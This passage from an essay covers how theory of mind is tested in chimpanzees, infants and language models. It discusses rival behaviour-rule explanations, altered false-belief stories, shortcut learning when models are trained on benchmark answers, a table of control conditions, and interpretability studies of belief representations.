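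Supporters of the behaviour-rule explanation can add a rule for each new situation, but the explanation predicts nothing if they add the rule only after seeing the result. Lurz instead proposes a single cue, a direct line from the competitor's eyes to the food, which covers many of the experiments. Halina agrees that a cue common to all of them would undermine the evidence, but argues that researchers have controlled for the likely candidates. In one study, for instance, chimpanzees had to consider what a competitor would be able to see, although it wasn't yet looking at anything relevant.

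The objection is more useful when the tester knows what a network was trained on, because the tester can then write down the rival rule in advance. The networks that Michelson and colleagues trained on a single combination of beliefs generalised only as far as a narrow rule predicts. With a large language model, the tester usually doesn't know what was in the training data and has to guess which combinations are new.

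### Buckets and blindfolds

Povinelli and Vonk wanted a different kind of experiment, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets. She can see with the blue one over her head, but the red one leaves her in total darkness. She then meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has presumably used her own experience to work out who can see her.

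The bucket's colour must be arbitrary, so that nothing about red suggests blindness. The chimpanzee must also never have watched anyone else act while wearing a bucket, or she could have learned a rule about what people in red buckets do.

*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* summarises a similar test that Atsushi Senju and colleagues ran with 18-month-old infants. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked the same but was see-through. They then watched a puppet remove an object while an actor wore the blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one expected the actor to act on a false belief. Both groups saw the same scene, so no rule about the scene alone can explain the difference.

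Results with animals vary. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens generalised from their own experience of looking through a peephole and guarded their food against a competitor they couldn't see. But as a group, they didn't take into account how little of the room each peephole showed.

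Lurz thinks results from even this design have a rival explanation. The chimpanzee may have learned only that she can't do much while wearing the red bucket, and expect the same of other wearers. He proposed another test, in which real bananas are yellow, worthless fakes are orange, and a red screen makes yellow things look orange. The subordinate chimpanzee learns about the screen, but the dominant one doesn't. If the subordinate then goes for a real banana behind the red screen, it seems to understand that the banana looks fake to the dominant.

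Using Lurz's own method, Buckner argued that a subordinate could learn to treat "yellow behind red" as equivalent to "orange in the open", and expect the dominant to ignore both. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals* suggests an even simpler rule, treating a red screen as an odd sort of obstacle to the dominant's gaze. The tests get harder to pass by following such rules, but someone can always propose another rule that would pass.

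Artificial agents have rarely faced this kind of test. Penn and Povinelli proposed a version with visors, which Michelson and colleagues left out of Standoff because it depends on learning from very few examples. For a language model, a tester could invent a display setting that hides certain files and give it a meaningless name. The model would first work under the setting itself, then have to help a partner who is using it. Because the setting is new, the model can't have read how people behave under it. The tester would have to avoid describing the setting's effects, since the model could apply the description to the partner without drawing on its own experience.

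### Twenty rules or nine links

Another reply is that modelling beliefs is simpler. Suppose Sally can learn where the marble is in four ways: by seeing it, touching it, hearing it roll or being told. Suppose her belief affects five things she does, such as where she looks and what she tells Anne. An agent that links each way of learning directly to each action needs 4 × 5 = 20 links. An agent that uses a single intermediate variable, "where Sally thinks the marble is", needs 4 + 5 = 9.

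Povinelli and Vonk argue that their account is simpler. A chimpanzee that attributes mental states must represent both those states and the behaviour that reveals them, while one that relies on behaviour need only represent the behaviour. They also point out that a category of behaviour can itself be an intermediate variable. For example, the category "threat display" connects many sights to many responses without any reference to a mind.

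Counting rules doesn't settle which mechanism an agent has, since evolution and training don't always find the simplest one. *Snipping or Editing?* (2016) describes how the philosopher Elliott Sober treats the problem as inferring what is inside a black box from its inputs and outputs. The count is still useful because the two mechanisms should learn differently. An agent might discover a fifth way for Sally to find out about the marble, perhaps a light that comes on when the marble is in the box, but see its effect on only one of her five actions. An agent with an intermediate variable should correctly predict the other four, whereas an agent with separate rules would have four more to learn.

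### Familiar stories

Shortcuts in trained systems are often cruder than the rules above. In 2023, Tomer Ullman exposed one by slightly changing a standard story. In the original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly said that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had passed still answered "chocolate". They seem to have responded to the type of story without using the fact that Sam could see the popcorn.

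Natalie Shapira and colleagues collected more altered stories. In one, a hard drive of audio files is labelled "video files", but a new engineer's boss tells her what is on it and to ignore the label. Models of the time failed many such items.

People also do worse on altered stories, though not nearly as badly as those models did. Hu and colleagues explain that the alterations add demands of their own. A model might fail because it doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. If a story specifies that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may also wrongly infer that the label is meant to be her only clue.

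These failures occurred in older models. Michal Kosinski's test already guarded against them by pairing each false-belief story with three in which the character's belief was true, then reversing all four. A model had to get all eight stories right, and GPT-4 usually did. The errors that 2026 models still make tend to occur in longer material, such as FANToM's conversations.

But better scores on the published alterations could also come from a shortcut, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and adds an entry whenever it gets one wrong. The program makes fewer mistakes over time but never learns to multiply. Similarly, once the transparent bag is well known, a model may learn the right answer to that story and nothing else. Testers therefore need new alterations, and preferably models that developers can't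 update between tests.

### Training on the answers

Generated questions often contain patterns that a model can learn. In ExploreToM, the correct answer is "yes" for 22 per cent of the questions and "no" for 4 per cent, so a model that always says "yes" would get about 85 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this imbalance kept models from learning to reason correctly, so the yes-or-no questions were left out when the researchers trained their own models.

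To find out whether a model needs to reason about beliefs to do well on such benchmarks, they trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions using two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. It earned 3 points for a correct answer in the right format, lost 1 for a wrong answer in that format, and lost 3 if the format was wrong. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model simply learned to produce the correct answers.

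The training questions modelled on Hi-ToM went up to third order, and the researchers kept the fourth-order ones for testing. The training did not include ToMi, an older benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Fourth-order: before | Reinforcement | Answers only | ToMi: before | Reinforcement | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
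| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

After a little training, a model with half a billion parameters did far better on the fourth-order questions than GPT-4o, which scored 46.2 per cent. The smaller model's written reasoning had almost disappeared. The 1.5B model's responses became 88 per cent shorter, and both trained models often just repeated the answer. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

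The 7B model continued to write out who had seen what. When GPT-4o-mini received this reasoning, its score rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent, or to 77.3 per cent when it received the reasoning without its conclusion. But the 7B model itself did no better than the version trained only on answers.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states step by step. The short responses are weak evidence for this, because a network can track beliefs internally without writing anything down. The fourth-order scores are stronger evidence, because You and colleagues found that hardly any of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have full effective order, and most have the same answer as a simpler question. A model that had learned to answer questions up to third order could therefore do well at fourth order without reasoning any more deeply.

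Training on answers alone also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, probably because they had learned to answer immediately. If they could still answer fourth-order questions that way, those questions may not require many steps of reasoning.

The trained models also did worse when a language model rewrote the ExploreToM stories as natural prose. The score of the 7B model trained on answers fell from about 95 to 76 per cent, while that of GPT-4o, which had no such training, fell only from 67 to 62. This suggests the trained models relied partly on the original format. But the rewriting may also have made some stories less clear. In one, "Brody moved the vintage typewriter" was changed to say that the typewriter "glided off its perch".

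### Five controls

Each control below changes the marble story so that an agent using a particular shortcut gives a different answer from one that tracks Sally's belief.

| Control | Change to the story | Answer from Sally's belief | Rival explanation, and its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-belief twin | Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box | Box | The agent recognises the story and gives its usual ending: basket |
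| Ignorance condition | Sally never saw where the marble was | No particular place | The agent assumes that anyone who missed something will be wrong: whichever container is empty |
| Irrelevant change | The marble stays in the basket, and Anne moves a book from the box to the basket | Basket | The agent names the container that something was taken out of: box |
| Reversed cue | Sally leaves a fork in the bedroom, and Anne moves it to the kitchen | Bedroom | The agent names the usual place for a fork: kitchen |
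| Unseen combination | Sally misses the move to the box, then Anne tells her that the marble is in the drawer | Drawer, if she trusts Anne | The agent has one rule for missed moves and none for false reports: basket |

In the ignorance condition, one prediction can't show that the agent expects nothing in particular, so the tester needs to run many trials or ask how likely each place is. For the last control, the tester also has to know that the agent hasn't met the combination before, which is easy to ensure for a network trained from scratch but much harder for a language model.

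The controls work best together. An agent that always names the object's starting place would pass the reversed cue and fail the true-belief twin. One that always names the object's real location would do the opposite. The same controls work in a grid world, where the reversed cue might be the colour of the puppet that is usually well informed.

### The same answers or the same computation?

An agent that passes all of these tests gives the answers that people give, but it may not reach them by the same computation. Saying that it does is a stronger claim. Hu and colleagues describe a still stronger one, that this shared computation is a theory, meaning a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which the agent runs backwards to infer beliefs from actions.

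Hu and colleagues think that tests should examine the computation an agent uses to produce its answers. In their example, an engineer hears that children show they recognise themselves in a mirror by touching a red dot on their forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot passes, but nobody would say that it recognises itself. There are also far too many social situations to test one by one, so we can predict little about the next case from a list of correct answers unless we know how the agent produced them.

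Some tests vary the situation while keeping the principle the same. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which a character goes through a hole in a barrier.

One argument for judging agents by their behaviour is that a machine can't be required to match a computation that nobody has identified. Psychologists don't agree on whether people judge others by using a theory, imagining themselves in the other person's place, or going straight from visible features to a judgement. Another argument is that someone who has to work with an agent mostly needs to know what it will do.

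Many philosophers define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what effects it has. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies this to Lurz's distinction between seeing and having a direct line of gaze. If the two concepts play the same role in an animal's predictions, they may refer to the same thing. Likewise, an agent's rule about where Sally last saw the marble is a model of her belief in every respect that matters if it covers every way she could find out where the marble is, every mistake she could make and everything she might do as a result.

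This argument depends on a complete rule. The robot with the red dot doesn't have one, so it would fail if someone put the dot on its arm.

The two sides therefore agree about lookup tables and crude tricks, and disagree only about an agent that responds correctly in every situation but computes its responses in an unfamiliar way. Nobody can test every situation, so even someone who cares only about behaviour can use evidence about the computation to judge whether success will carry over to new cases.

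### Looking inside the models

Researchers can directly examine a language model's internal activity much more easily than a chimpanzee's. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short grid-world videos with matching text. Each video has two agents and three rooms, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. The videos come in pairs, with the main character's belief true in one and false in the other.

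The researchers gave two models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, these stories together with correct or incorrect statements about what the character believes. They recorded the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between parts of the input, and trained a simple classifier for each head to tell from this activity whether the statement was correct. The classifiers were accurate for many heads in the middle and later layers, but not for those in the first layers. When the researchers shifted the activity of the most informative heads towards the "correct" side, the models answered belief questions better without retraining.

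The classification shows that the model contains information about the character's belief, but not that the model uses it. A classifier can also find information that merely accompanies the belief, such as whether the door was closed. The shift is better evidence because it changed the answers. But the researchers had labelled the activity by whether a statement was correct, so the direction they found may represent correctness for this kind of question rather than the character's belief.

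Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced the steps more closely in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not see what the other does. The researchers copied the model's internal activity from one story into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as they predicted. They found that the model marks characters, objects and states by order of appearance, and uses these marks to look up the state that goes with the character in the question. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further mark links the two. Together, the marks form a record of who knows what, much like the third rule for competitive feeding, and the copying tests show that the model uses it. The stories were very simple, though, so the same mechanism may not handle lies, guesses or degrees of confidence.

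You et al. (2026) hid paragraphs of the story from Gemma and Qwen3. The experiment shows which events the models used, but not what the models computed from those events.

A more demanding experiment would change only the model's record of where Sally thinks the marble is. If that record works as a belief, its predictions about where she will look, what she will tell Anne and whether she will be surprised should change. Its answers about where the marble really is and what Anne believes should stay the same.
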